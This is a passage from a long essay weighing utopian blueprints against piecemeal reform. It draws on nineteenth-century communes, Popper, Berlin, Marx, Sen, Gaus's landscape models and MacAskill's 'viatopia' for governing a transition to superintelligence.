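| North American Phalanx, New Jersey | 1843–55 | 112 | Its mill burned down, and members voted not to rebuild with outside money |
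| Wisconsin Phalanx | 1844–50 | 180 | Key members took the chance to sell their property at a large profit |

Brook Farm closed with a debt of $17,445, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth. But money does not explain every failure. The Wisconsin Phalanx also failed, although it ran a successful farm and reduced its debt year by year. Its leader was a freethinker, while other members were Baptists and Methodists with strict rules of conduct. Some members wanted to farm together but live separately. Members of other phalanxes quarrelled about alcohol, shared meals, unequal wages and work on Sundays. Fourier's followers had expected his science of human nature to harmonise such differences.

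A Fourierist could reply that nobody ever tried the plan. The largest phalanx had 420 residents, about a quarter of Fourier's number, and most phalanxes started in a hurry, with too little capital and hardly any selection of members. This defence is fair, but it reveals another weakness in the design, which described the finished society in great detail but not what 150 people with a mortgage should do first. In the North American Phalanx, this became a permanent quarrel between the New York backers, who wanted a full-scale model phalanx immediately, and the residents, who preferred to let it grow slowly.

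Owen's written plan was much looser. His *Constitution of the Preliminary Society of New Harmony* promised members the greatest amount of happiness, equal living conditions, liberty of conscience, and care in sickness and old age. He publicly invited the "industrious and well disposed of all nations", and 800 people arrived within six weeks. He then left for Europe. In *History of American Socialisms*, John Humphrey Noyes (1870) counts seven constitutions in less than seventeen months. Owen had meant to prepare members for three years before they shared all property, but they began doing so after nine months. A council of six failed to govern, so the members asked Owen to manage everything himself. Later they abolished all the offices and appointed three dictators. A few weeks after that, Owen proposed to govern with four people of his choice, under an arrangement nobody could alter for five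 years.

People who had been there blamed Owen's absence, a dishonest partner who set up a distillery, or Owen's refusal to give up ownership of the land. Noyes thought the main causes were that the members shared no religion and had not known one another beforehand. He led a religious community himself, so this verdict suited him, but he had good evidence for it. The Harmonists, a German Protestant sect, had built the village and prospered there for ten years with about as many people, so the land and buildings were not the problem. But the Harmonists shared a faith, had emigrated together, obeyed one preacher and had given up sex, so it is hard to tell which of these differences from Owen's followers mattered. Their success suggests that a planned community can last if its members already agree about how to live, but that homogeneity is what puts Karnofsky's readers off.

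Noyes found out how long 31 communities from the two movements had lasted, and 25 of them had lasted less than three years. Parts of their plans did better. Fourierists sponsored a chain of cooperative shops, and more than 230 were open in New England and New York by the end of the 1840s. Customers could buy cheap flour there without accepting Fourier's theory of personalities.

### Popper and Berlin on coercion

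Anyone who disliked a phalanx could leave, and the failures mostly cost people their savings and a few years of their lives. The philosopher Karl Popper was worried about blueprints in the hands of people who control a state. Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, argues that they lead to violence by their nature, and not only because cruel people happen to adopt them. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) identifies three assumptions behind his argument:

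1. People have different ideas of the ideal society.
2. At least sometimes, these ideas conflict.
3. Rational argument cannot settle which ultimate aim is right.

A utopian who cannot persuade his rivals by argument must defeat them some other way. The danger grows with time, because building a new society takes decades and people may change their minds about the goal. The planners must then suppress the new ideas or admit that everyone's sacrifices were for nothing. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Politics of Democracy*, Popper adds that a blueprint for a whole society requires "a strong centralized rule of a few".

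The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that even unlimited power and complete agreement would not be enough, because good things conflict. The Great Ideas (2022) reprints some of his examples: strict justice leaves no room for mercy, careful planning gets in the way of spontaneity, and a patient who learns that she has an incurable disease is neither happier nor freer for knowing it. In a passage that The Open University reprints, Berlin blames the slaughter of individuals for great ideals mainly on the belief that there is a "final solution" in which all these values fit together, a belief that can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. In The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he says that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion" and that the idealists eventually forget their goal but go on sacrificing people.

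"Invariably" is too strong. Fourier believed in a single ideal as firmly as anyone, and his American followers forced nobody to live by it. But their communities soon broke up, partly because people who disagreed could sell their shares and leave. A government that plans a whole economy cannot easily allow this, since its plan depends on farmers staying on the farms. It has to either change the plan or stop people from leaving. This choice seems to explain the link between blueprints and coercion better than Popper's third assumption, which is doubtful because people do sometimes change their ultimate aims after an argument, as some slave owners did.

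The scale of a reform also affects how much harm its faults do. The essay *Real Utopias* imagines a Chinese critic in the 1930s who proposes collective farms because tenant farming is unfair and inefficient. A careful study of how ordinary people would behave on such farms might have predicted that many would leave the work to others, that local officials would become petty tyrants, and that people would eat too much of the common stock. China's leaders introduced collective farming nationwide, and these faults contributed to the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions. A phalanx with the same faults would have closed within two years, and its members would have gone back to their old jobs.

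### Why Marx and Engels refused to describe communism

Marx and Engels had read Fourier and Owen, and they rejected planning the future society. Marx said he would not write recipes for the "cook-shops of the future". He and Engels had a vague vision of communism, but they left out the kind of detail found in Fourier's hour-by-hour work schedules and Owen's divorce procedures. At times Engels thought socialists should say only what would disappear from society, not what would replace it. Karnofsky's survey respondents stopped agreeing at roughly that point.

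David Leopold, in *On Marxian Utopophobia*, finds three arguments for this refusal and rejects all three as reasons to give up blueprints altogether.

**Blueprints are undemocratic.** This objection holds that people should decide for themselves how to live, and that a plan made in advance takes the decision away. Engels wrote that a generation brought up in the new society would decide relations between the sexes for itself and would "not care a damn" what his own generation thought. Leopold doubts that this argument was as important to Marx and Engels as it is to their commentators. He also replies that a plan does not force anyone to follow it. A guidebook may list a trip up the Eiffel Tower as essential, but a tourist who is afraid of heights can skip it and still use the book to choose what to do. We should object instead to compulsory plans, or to plans that give people no say in their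 government.

A plan for a future society can be useful without being accurate. In 1881 a Dutch socialist asked Marx which laws a socialist government should pass first, and Marx answered that this would depend entirely on circumstances nobody could yet know. Before 1789, he said, the French middle class had known its general demands, but nobody had the least idea how it would put them into practice. Leopold agrees that we cannot draw up an accurate plan. But a woman who decides where she wants to be in fifteen years is more likely to get the life she wants than if she had never thought about it, even though she will not foresee a bereavement or an unexpected job. She should be ready to revise her plan when such things happen.

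Marx and Engels thought blueprints were unnecessary because the basic structure of socialism was already developing inside capitalism. Workers had to bring socialism about, but they did not have to design it. Leopold objects that neither man explained where the design would come from, and that the later history of capitalism has made the theory less plausible. The history of cooperatives supports him. Marx saw workers' cooperatives as the first signs of the new society, but at least some of them did not arise on their own. By Guarneri's account, several American ones started because Fourierists came back from France and publicised the idea.

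This third argument matters most, because if it is wrong, somebody has to do the designing. The refusal left practical questions open, such as who sets the price of bread when there is no market, what happens if the workers in a factory disagree with the ministry, and how people get rid of a leader they no longer trust. The Bolsheviks found few answers in Marx when they took power in Russia in 1917. Over the next twelve years or so, they seized the peasants' grain, then let peasants sell it privately, then forced them onto collective farms.

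Leopold thinks it plausible that some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century partly reflect this failure to think about institutions. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who used Marx's own kitchen metaphor against him, saying that people who refuse to write recipes cannot count on liking the food. Popper also criticised Marx for discouraging the study of how to run a new society, but still classed him as a utopian engineer who would sacrifice the present for an absolute goal. So the Soviet Union serves as a warning both against blueprints and against having none. In *Why Utopia?* (2013), the economist John Quiggin observes that Marx's attacks on utopian socialists did not stop millions from placing utopian hopes in the Soviet Union. A reader replied that the Soviet authorities themselves used "utopian" as an insult and justified everything by stern necessity and the laws of history.

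One country's history cannot settle this dispute. Soviet planners had extremely detailed targets for steel and grain, but no worked-out way for the public to dismiss the planners themselves. Whether we blame the detailed targets or the lack of accountability more, a vague vision does not by itself protect people from tyranny. Like Marx, Karnofsky is reluctant to describe the destination, but he wants to get there through separate decisions that people can later abandon, whereas Marx expected a revolution.

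### Reform one step at a time

Popper proposed piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers look for the most urgent evils, make a limited change, see whether it works, and correct it if it does not. They need to agree only about the evil in front of them, not about the ideal society. They can also learn more from their mistakes. If employment falls after a government changes one tax, it has some idea why, but if it changed taxes, schools, property law and the currency in the same year, it will probably never find out. Popper's examples in *Utopia and Violence* include guaranteeing everyone a minimum income and building hospitals. Fourier had included a guaranteed minimum in his blueprint more than a century before, so piecemeal reformers can evidently find good ideas in plans they would never adopt as a whole.

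The best case for this method may be what social democrats achieved in rich countries after 1945 without needing to design a final society first. In Quiggin's account, they almost eliminated the risk that unemployment, illness or old age would leave a worker destitute. When they started, the law in many places enforced discrimination by race and sex, which was generally illegal a few decades later.

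Quiggin's history also contains some warnings. Governments could make these small changes partly because of two large shocks: the Great Depression had discredited free markets, and the war had given governments control of the economy. Most social democrats also assumed that progress would continue until a genuinely socialist society emerged. Instead, power and wealth moved back towards employers and investors from the 1970s. Many libertarians would call that an improvement, but it was not what the social democrats had expected. With a vague vision and a good method, they got much of the way to a more comfortable society, but not to the socialist one they had hoped for.

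Berlin expected this kind of disappointment. In a passage quoted by the website Philosophy Break, he says that children get the freedom and wealth their grandparents longed for, forget the old ills, and face new problems "brought about by the very solutions of the old ones". This is a good argument against expecting a final, perfect state. But reform can still achieve something, because the new problems can be smaller than the old ones, as when obesity, though serious, replaces famine.

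### Living through 300 years

Karnofsky imagines a visitor from 300 years ago who is horrified by the present but might have accepted it one step at a time. He concludes that people are justified in resisting a very different world if they have not been through the process that leads to it. He thinks this partly explains why radical utopias do not appeal to us.

Three hundred years spans about twelve generations, and each grew up with its parents' changes already in place. If every generation keeps 95% of the values it inherits and approves of what replaces the rest, only about 54% of the original values are left after twelve generations (0.95<sup>12</sup>), even though nobody regretted any step. The last generation would be content with the result whether the new values were better or worse than the old ones, so its approval might be a sign of drift rather than improvement.

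For some changes, we can rule this out. A mother from 1725 who had buried three of her children could approve of vaccines, by her own standards, on the day she arrived in the present. She might accept other changes after learning more facts. If she believed that a country without a powerful king must collapse into civil war, a few years in modern Switzerland could change her mind. But perhaps she would accept modern attitudes to religion or sex only if she had grown up with them. Those attitudes could still be right, but our comfort with them would be poor evidence that they are.

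The thought experiment also leaves out how comfortable people were at the earlier stages. A prosperous Englishman who began the journey in 1725 would probably have felt fine about 1750 too, when British ships carried tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year.

### Wrongs that reformers did not see

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that such blindness is normal. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid classes. These societies were unjust largely because of what people believed, and their poverty did not make so much injustice necessary. The paper says the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims.

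That last claim seems doubtful for slavery, since enslaved people ran away and rebelled wherever slavery existed. Many of them knew that something was wrong but had no power to change it. This matters for Popper's method because piecemeal reformers fix the problems they recognise, and they are more likely to recognise a problem if the people who suffer from it can vote, publish or go on strike.

Farm animals can't do any of these things. Forethought estimates that tens of billions of them live in misery every year, and suggests that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago, despite the steps Karnofsky describes. Someone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters very little can reject this conclusion. But industrial farming mostly developed in the last hundred years, which shows that a society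 can introduce an enormous new source of suffering while its reformers are succeeding on other problems.

People with other moral views see other catastrophes in the present. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year as deaths, over a hundred times the number of homicides. People who give equal weight to everyone in the world point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers regret the decline of faith, and socialists object to the extremes of wealth. These critics cannot all be right, but they agree that the present is deeply flawed, and some of them blame the gradual changes of the last sixty years.

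The main reply in favour of reform is that it did end some of these wrongs. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire by an Act of Parliament in 1833, after decades of petitions and pamphlets. Women won the vote in one country after another. These changes look like more than drift, because the people who had suffered welcomed them at once, and many opponents changed their minds after hearing evidence. But gradual reform did not end slavery everywhere. In Haiti it ended through a revolution, and in the United States it took a civil war. Reform was also very slow. People had kept slaves for thousands of years, and a philosopher in 1700 would have found little evidence that reform would eventually end slavery.

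Hindsight also makes the record of gradual reform look better, because we tend to count as reforms the changes we now approve of. In the early twentieth century, reformers persuaded more than thirty American states to allow forced sterilisation, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people. The campaigners worked one law at a time, had respectable scientific support, and believed they were removing an evil. Later reformers repealed the laws, which shows that gradual reform can correct its mistakes, though too late for the people already sterilised. Blueprints may suffer from the opposite bias. The American constitution of 1787 was a detailed design for a new government and has lasted more than two centuries, but few people think of it when they say that blueprints fail. It covered only the government and included a procedure for amending it, and it also protected slavery.

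The number of independent cases is smaller than it looks. The 29 phalanxes all followed the same philosopher in the same country, mostly in the same decade, so they are closer to one experiment than to 29. Communist governments learned from one another, and so did social democratic ones.

All these people or their successors could also try again. The members of Brook Farm went home, American states repealed their sterilisation laws, and Communist rule in Russia ended after 74 years. Nobody has seen a species choose a future that it could not later change. If a government in 1700 had been able to impose its laws on the whole world for ever, those laws would probably have allowed slavery.

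## Whether small steps can reach an undescribed good: the theory

Gradual improvement depends on the ability to undo mistakes, which a government would take away by making its laws permanent. People must also be able to tell whether a small change would make their society better or worse. And each improvement must lead to others, because a society could decide every question correctly and still run out of small improvements long before it became glorious. We cannot learn from history how often that happens, since nobody knows how good the untried societies would have been. Philosophers and economists have therefore studied the problem with simplified models.

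### Comparing without a picture of the best

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2009) advises people who want a more just society to look for injustices they can remove, and can agree to remove after discussing their reasons, rather than begin by asking what a perfectly just society would look like. His examples include slavery, torture and chronic hunger. This is close to Popper's advice, but Sen also gives a logical reason for it. To find out whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is taller, we compare the two, and knowing that Everest is taller than both doesn't help. openDemocracy reports a similar example from art. A person who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the most perfect picture in the world still has to decide whether she prefers a Picasso or a Van Gogh.

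Sen allows for people holding different principles. He imagines three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. All three claims have some force, and we may be unsure who should have the flute even after weighing them. Any ranking of societies will contain gaps like this. But we can know that abolishing slavery is an improvement even if we never know whether a top tax rate of 40% is more just than one of 41%.

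A review in La Vie des idées objects that mountains have an agreed measure, their height, while people who argue about justice disagree about what to measure. One may care most about liberty and another about happiness. That is true, but people can use a measure without being able to describe the best society. Someone who cares about happiness can see that ending a famine is an improvement without knowing how the happiest possible people would live.

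People can also misjudge a practice because everyone around them accepts it. Sen quotes Adam Smith on the killing of newborn babies in ancient Greece, which was so customary that even Plato and Aristotle approved of it. Following Smith, Sen recommends listening to people from other societies, who do not share our habits, though we need not accept everything they say. This helps with local prejudices but not with mistakes that every society may share, and we cannot consult people who will live in the far future.

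Sen's method has trouble with sacrifices too. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, raises the possibility that a society could become more just in the long run only if one generation lost out for the sake of later ones. Someone who compares the present only with societies one step away would always refuse that sacrifice. To see what she is missing, she needs to know something about societies several steps away, though she does not need a picture of the best one.

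### Getting stuck on a low peak

Imagine six possible societies in a row, each one reform away from its neighbours. Their values are

3, 5, 4, 2, 7, 10.

A reformer who starts in a society worth 3 and accepts only improvements moves to 5 and stops there, because the next society is worth 4. If she had started at 2, the same method would have taken her to 7 and then to 10. Looking ahead from 5 helps only if she can judge a society three reforms away, which is the nearest one better than her own.

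Suppose she persuades everyone to cross the gap, and each society lasts for one generation. The next two generations live at 4 and 2 instead of 5, a total loss of 4. The third gains 2, and each generation after that gains 5. The total gains exceed the losses by the fourth generation, but they don't compensate the people who live at 2, who will have suffered for nothing if she was wrong about the 7 and the 10.

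The political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) argues that the choice between improving things now and moving towards an ideal is almost unavoidable, because institutions affect one another. He develops an example from the social scientist Scott Page, in which markets, bureaucrats or voters can control each area of policy. At present, bureaucrats decide on public goods such as roads, and markets determine private goods, incomes and jobs. Gaus imagines a socialist who scores this society at 50 and her ideal at 100. Her ideal keeps the market for private goods and lets voters decide everything else.

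She could start by letting voters decide on public goods. That brings society closer to her ideal, but the score may fall to 40, because incomes are still very unequal and the rich can dominate the vote. Or she could put officials in charge of incomes, which raises the score to 60 but makes society less like her ideal.

Gaus generalizes the point with a model from biology, Stuart Kauffman's NK model. N is the number of features that can vary, and K is the number of other features that affect how well each one works. If K is 0, each feature contributes independently, so improving them one at a time always leads to the best combination. If every feature affects every other, changing one can alter the effect of all the rest, so the value of a society is no guide to the value of societies that differ from it in just one feature. Philosophers call a landscape with many separate peaks "rugged".

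There can be very many peaks. With ten areas of policy and three ways to run each, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible societies, each with 20 neighbours that differ from it in one area. If the societies' values were unrelated, each society would have a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all its neighbours, so a reformer could get stuck on any of about 2,800 peaks. Real societies are presumably less chaotic. But Gaus points to the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of real institutions depend strongly on one another, so changing one can produce very different results.

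As Holbo (2016) explains in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus thinks we should probably climb the mountain we are on rather than head for the highest one. We probably cannot see the highest one from here, because our knowledge of how institutions work comes from societies like ours. Gaus also expects that people who came closer to their ideal would learn more about it and change their minds, perhaps after they had passed the place they would now prefer.

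### How often improvers get stuck

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used computer simulations to estimate how much a reformer loses by accepting only improvements. They placed 1,089 imaginary societies on a square grid, with similar societies close together and no sudden jumps in value. "Improvers" moved to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stopped when none was better than their own. "Ideal-seekers" knew where the best society was and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to it, even if that square was worse than their own. In a second experiment, the researchers removed between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that nobody could create in practice.

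| Result | Improvers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the best society, all squares present | 35% | 100% |
| Reached the best society, some squares missing | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value for those who failed, some squares missing | 56% of the best | 37% of the best |
| Ended worse off than they began, some squares missing | 0% | 6% |

In the first experiment, small steps took improvers from about 24% of the best value, on average, to about 73%. (By Hankins and colleagues' definition, 73% is the average for all improvers, although they describe it as the average for those who got stuck. The average for those who got stuck must have been about 58%.) The ideal-seekers did better in the end, but 17% of their steps made life worse. If each step took a generation, about one generation in six would have seen a decline.

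The 73% depends on how the researchers generated the values. If a few societies were a thousand times better than all the others, an improver who got stuck would miss nearly all the achievable value. Hankins and colleagues also say that their first experiment is extremely generous to ideal-seekers, who know exactly where the ideal is and can always get there. A person with only a vague vision cannot use the ideal-seekers' method, so for her the gap between the two groups is an estimate of how much value she loses by not knowing where the ideal is.

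### Reforms that only work together

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a version of this problem in 1956, long before Gaus, in their general theory of second best. If a real economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal economy, meeting as many of the others as possible may make things worse.

For example, suppose a single company makes all of a country's paint. Buyers value the first tonne at about £100 and each further tonne at £1 less. A tonne costs £20 to make and does £50 of harm to people who live near the factory. For q tonnes, the value to buyers minus the production costs and the harm is

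30q − q²/2.

An ideal economy would have many competing firms and a pollution tax of £50 a tonne. Competing firms produce until the price falls to their costs, which means 80 tonnes without the tax and 30 with it. A monopoly produces half as much in each case, to keep the price up. The table shows the net benefit to society.

| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | £400 | £337.50 |
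| Competition | −£800 | £450 |

When the monopoly is untaxed, either reform alone does harm. The monopoly makes 40 tonnes, not far above the ideal 30. Competition alone doubles output to 80, and the tax alone cuts it to 15, which is far too little. Both reforms together are an improvement. A reformer who makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore keep the polluting monopoly forever.

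She can escape by putting both reforms in one bill. So the risk of getting stuck depends partly on how small the steps are, and Karnofsky does not say that each must be tiny. But larger steps are harder to choose. In Page's example with ten areas of policy, there are 20 ways to change one area, 180 to change two, and 960 to change three. The reformer also knows less about how each combination would work and, as Popper warned, learns less if it fails.

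### The order of improvements

Reformers can also make the right changes in the wrong order. Bostrom thinks humanity ultimately needs more technology, more coordination and more insight, but he denies that more of any one is always good. His weapon that anybody could make would be a case of technology arriving before coordination. Coordination could arrive before insight if the whole world agreed to enforce a moral code that was badly wrong. Bostrom suggests that mass surveillance and drugs that act on the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

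Suppose a new technology carries a 10% risk of extinction per century in a divided world and 1% in a united one, and uniting the world takes a century. If people develop the technology first, they have a 90% chance of surviving the century in which they unite. If they unite first, they never face the 10% risk. Both routes lead to the same society, and every step on either may look like an improvement to the people who take it.

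Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or travel through space for a long time, but in mid-air it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Using less fuel to hover would keep it in place for longer, but it would then crash. The crew should instead burn fuel faster to escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that we should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state.

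Bostrom's rocket analogy explains well how a choice can look prudent at each moment and still be fatal. But it assumes that we have already left the ground and cannot land. Someone who thinks humanity is more like an aeroplane, which can circle while the pilots study the map, would draw the opposite conclusion about speed. Engineers know how much fuel a rocket needs, but Bostrom admits that nobody has solved the equivalent problem for humanity.

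He adds that people cannot deal with existential risk by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time, because there may be no next time. People taking small steps therefore need at least one safeguard that makes them think beyond the next step. Before making a change, they should ask whether they could reverse it, and demand much stronger evidence if they could not.

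### Many societies instead of one

A society can also avoid getting stuck if its members try many different ways of life at once. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) describes Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", a world of many communities with different ideals, where people are free to leave and nobody can impose an ideal on others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick contrasts designing a good society, by working out what it should be like and then building it, with filtering, which starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. He prefers filtering because he thinks people are too complicated and too different from one another for anybody to design a society that suits them all. His filter is mainly the freedom to leave, because a community that makes people miserable will lose its members.

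People need to know very little about the destination for this to work. They only have to notice that life is better in a neighboring community. It also helps with rugged landscapes. In the first experiment by Hankins and colleagues, an improver had a 35% chance of reaching the best society. If ten communities started in different places and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would get there would be 1 − 0.65<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%. The true figure would be lower, because on some landscapes few starting points lead to the best society. But once one community had reached it, a family could move there from a society worth 5 without first living through the ones worth 4 and 2.

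The filter selects the communities that attract and keep people, and these may not be the best ones. Children do not choose where they grow up, farm animals cannot leave, and people without savings may find it hard to. Communities can also grow without making people happy. Suppose a contented community grows by 1% per generation and a fanatical one of the same size grows by 5%, because it tells its members to have large families. After fifty generations, the fanatics outnumber the others by about seven to one. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, addresses this problem by suggesting that we encourage many types of civilisation, on the condition that the ones that spread tend to be the ones where people fare well.

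Some authority also has to protect the right to leave and stop one community from attacking the rest. So although Nozick's framework leaves the design of communities open, it has to settle the design of this authority. If one community could build a weapon that kills everyone, the authority would need considerable power.

### Protopia and the long reflection

The futurist Kevin Kelly uses the word "protopia" for a society that keeps getting slightly better. MacAskill uses "protopianism" for the view that we should solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without any larger idea of where society should go. He identifies this view with Popper's piecemeal engineering. He sees much to recommend it, but compares it to a computer program that always moves uphill from its current position.

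MacAskill worries less about getting stuck than about whether protopianism can guide people through many huge problems at once. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain, to create such problems. People will then have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security. He thinks protopianism either gives no answer or favours quick gains even when they make the long-term future worse.

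A fast transition would also leave little time to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of progress in a decade, and opportunities that disappear early. At that speed, a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of change before the next election. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill favours slowing down once AI systems can do AI research themselves, and holding an international convention to decide what to do next. He opposes a ban on training more capable models before then, partly because less careful companies would catch up. Tristan Katz, another commenter on the essay, thinks delay should come first, and that anyone who describes a good future after superintelligence should say so.

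Rapid change is a problem for small steps, but it does not mean that people need a vision of the whole future. A protopian could agree that extinction is the most urgent problem. She could also count the loss of time to correct mistakes as an urgent problem in its own right, and support slowing down for that reason.

Ord and MacAskill earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what the most flourishing society would be. This would appeal to someone with a vague vision, because she could wait until after the debate to describe the good future. But in the meantime some people would want to settle other planets or redesign their children, and someone would have to prevent any choice that pre-empted the outcome of the debate. The longer the reflection lasted, the more it would resemble a permanent society with its own rulers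 and habits. MacAskill now thinks it might not need to last long, because superintelligent systems could do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill presented viatopia as a broader idea than the long reflection, which is one version of it. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

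The earlier row of societies shows how viatopia differs from protopia. For a reformer who accepts only improvements, the society worth 2 is a better waystation than the one worth 5, because improvements lead from it to the one worth 10, but a protopian would never choose it. MacAskill would judge each society by where it is likely to lead as well as by how good life is there now.

MacAskill defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, judged from today. If the only possible outcomes are the best one, worth 1, and extinction, worth 0, a society with a 45% chance of extinction still counts as a viatopia, though few people would describe it as on track. But a society certain to become a common-sense utopia would not count if that utopia were worth only 10%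 of the best outcome. For people who doubt that we can measure value in numbers, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

To say what such a society would contain, he borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought lists five possible "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

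- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society also has to be able to steer. MacAskill wants it to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions that give people as much of what they value as possible, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional and leaves a concrete description of viatopia to later essays.

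### Would everyone want the same waystation?

Much of the list is widely acceptable. A socialist, a libertarian and a Buddhist can all want to avoid nuclear war. But the primitivists in Fernando's surveys would not regard advanced technology as a benefit. They could decline to use it themselves, but they would still be affected by their neighbours' use of it, for example through aircraft noise. Some religious parents would also object to a society that encourages their children to question inherited values. So the list favours people who want to keep choosing how to live over people who think they have already found the right way.

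That preference may be reasonable, given how often confident people have been wrong. It is still a moral view, and MacAskill needs to defend it as one.

Wei Dai, another commenter, points out a further difficulty with the goal of letting better arguments win, which is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that AI is likely to make this worse, or at least not much better. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and are reluctant to admit it. He believes a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. This seems too pessimistic for some questions. People who disagreed about nearly everything else came to agree that slavery was wrong, without first agreeing on a method.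 But that took a very long time, and the same process might not work for questions about digital minds or the settlement of space.

### When its goods conflict

A reader, David Mathers, asks why we should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. If we are just as bad at it, he says, changing the target is useless or worse. MacAskill's examples of the teenager and the adventurers partly answer this. Safety and knowledge are useful for reaching many different goals, and people can recognise them today. But protopians want these things too, and Simon asks for cases where the viatopian and protopian approaches would lead to different actions.

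One such case would be a treaty that ended a damaging dispute over the Moon tomorrow but fixed the ownership of the whole solar system for ever. A protopian who looked only at the dispute would sign it, while someone aiming for viatopia would ask for a treaty that expires. MacAskill's own example of speeding up or slowing down AI is harder, because his list supports both sides. Faster progress would bring abundance and technology sooner, but slower progress might reduce the risk of catastrophe.

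Under his definition, the right choice in principle is the option with the higher expected value. In practice, finding that option requires the estimates that a vague vision cannot supply. Suppose an open policy on biological research gives humanity a 90% chance of survival and, if it survives, a 60% chance of a near-best future, while a restrictive policy gives 98% and 50%. If every other outcome is worth nothing, the open policy is better, by 54% to 49%. But nobody can estimate such figures precisely enough to tell 60% from 54%, and at 54% the restrictive policy is better, by 49% to 48.6%.

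Simon would leave many of these trade-offs to markets. He suggests that governments prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, tax harmful side effects, and let the future emerge from people's choices. He cites two economic theorems to support the claim that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replies that the theorems do not show this. The first shows only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can satisfy that condition. The second shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a suitable redistribution of wealth, which may have to be radical. Simon agrees that redistribution matters, but still thinks that existing taxes and institutions are a good place to start.

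The list of primary goods therefore works better as a checklist than as a ranking. A government can use it to notice that a plan for rapid growth has left out safety, but not to decide how much growth to give up for it.

### Who keeps it stable?

Mathers also noticed that the essay does not mention the concentration of wealth or power. MacAskill addresses this in 80,000 Hours's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). The key questions about viatopia in the published summary include how widely to distribute power, whether to share it with AI systems and future generations, and when to make major decisions.

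He says that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power, and he does not find this unreasonable. If any of a hundred groups could build a weapon that kills everyone, a single strong authority might be the safest way to survive. But he thinks such an authority would probably not lead humanity to a near-best future. Any one ruler probably has mistaken moral views and would keep some of them even after reflection. The people who reach absolute power are also not a random sample, as the examples of Stalin, Hitler and Mao suggest. And a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict has fewer chances to learn that he is wrong.

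MacAskill would rather see several democracies build superintelligence together than have one country do so alone. If each of five democracies had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and these chances were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. But the chances are not independent, because the same technology or economic crisis could affect all five. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that some people had called such a project dystopian, since it would have to keep its competitors behind. MacAskill agreed that there is "a huge tension".

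His model for a stable viatopia is the American Constitutional Convention. He wants to make a process of deliberation and experiment permanent, without fixing its results. A reader of Forethought's newsletter goes further and wants society to treat every answer as provisional, even after aeons, so that it never settles for a vision that merely seems grand at the time. Another reader doubts that humanity could agree on a process at all. He writes that if "we" could productively discuss where to go, we would already have done so, and that the hope of consensus is itself utopian.

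A permanent process cannot be completely open. If a majority may abolish elections, one bad vote can end the process, so the rules have to forbid some choices. They must also protect the people and other beings who have no vote. The American constitution made amendment difficult, which protected freedom of speech and also helped to protect slavery. The founders of a viatopia would have to decide, before the long debate about values had taken place, which of their own convictions deserved that kind of protection.

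## Political objections to vague visions

Some critics think writers on existential risk have already imposed their own convictions on everyone by deciding what counts as losing the future. Others fear what people will do for an immense good that nobody has described. Still others regard the hope for that good as a disguised religion.

### A picture hidden in the definitions

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the most widely used definitions of existential risk contain a picture of the future that few people share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and find three beliefs behind it:

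- transhumanism, the view that it is good to explore ways of living beyond the human, with longer lives, greater intelligence and more pleasure
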